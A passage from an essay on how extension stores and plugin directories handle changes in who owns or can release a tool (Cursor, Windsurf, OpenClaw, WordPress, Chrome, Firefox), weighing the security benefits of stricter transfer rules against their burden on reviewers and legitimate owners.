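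In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had obtained the right to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion. That option doesn't establish who owned Cursor by the end of the year. Such a purchase would transfer the whole company, so the editor could keep its name, accounts and update servers, and no extension store would have a transfer to record. Cursor traced the malicious extension of October 2026 to stolen credentials, and nothing connects it to a change of owner.

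Windsurf, another code editor with a built-in agent, did change owners. In July 2025 Google hired its chief executive and some of its staff, and days later the AI company Cognition bought the product and the brand. Again, no misuse is documented. Many users will hear of sales like these from the press, so a notice from a store would help much more when a little-known developer sells a tool server.

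OpenClaw is closer to a volunteer handover. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, said in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. A foundation can spread release rights among several people, which may protect users better than a single maintainer did. A rule that flagged every change of control as a danger sign would treat this handover like the sale of QuickLens.

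### The case against heavier rules

WordPress has partly withdrawn a rule that barred owners of featured and beta plugins from transferring them or changing who could release updates. The rule was meant partly to limit the damage if someone compromised a plugin. According to dd32, in *Featured plugins can't change committers*, the restrictions caused "friction for authors", many of whom didn't understand them, when WordPress began rotating new plugins into the featured category. Owners can now add and remove people again, and WordPress sends the plugins team a notice of each change for review. This keeps most of the rule's benefit if someone reads the notices.

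Reviewers also have limited time, and checking harmless transfers leaves them less time for suspicious code. WP Tavern's *Plugin Directory Limits Ownership and Committer Changes* called requiring manual approval every time a plugin owner changes who has release rights a potential "management nightmare". According to *X-post*, the queue of new WordPress plugins reached about 1,050 in April 2026 before more reviewers helped to clear it.

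Strict transfer rules can also lock out real owners. In *URGENT*, Jay (2026) described trying for more than 40 days to get Google to transfer a Featured extension after an old phone number made the original account inaccessible. Jay offered the registration fee receipt as proof of ownership. Google has good reason to be careful, since a thief could tell the same story, but an extension gets no security fixes while its developer can't log in. *Ownership transfer* records a similar Firefox case, in which a company asked for control of an add-on and was told that a transfer might not be possible because the account's email address didn't belong to the company's domain.

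Stricter rules would also make extensions harder to sell, so more developers might abandon theirs and leave nobody to fix the flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some allowance for small companies, which can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Store rules could also make allowances, based on what a program can access. An extension that changes the colour of one website doesn't need the same treatment after a sale as an agent that can read its users' email.
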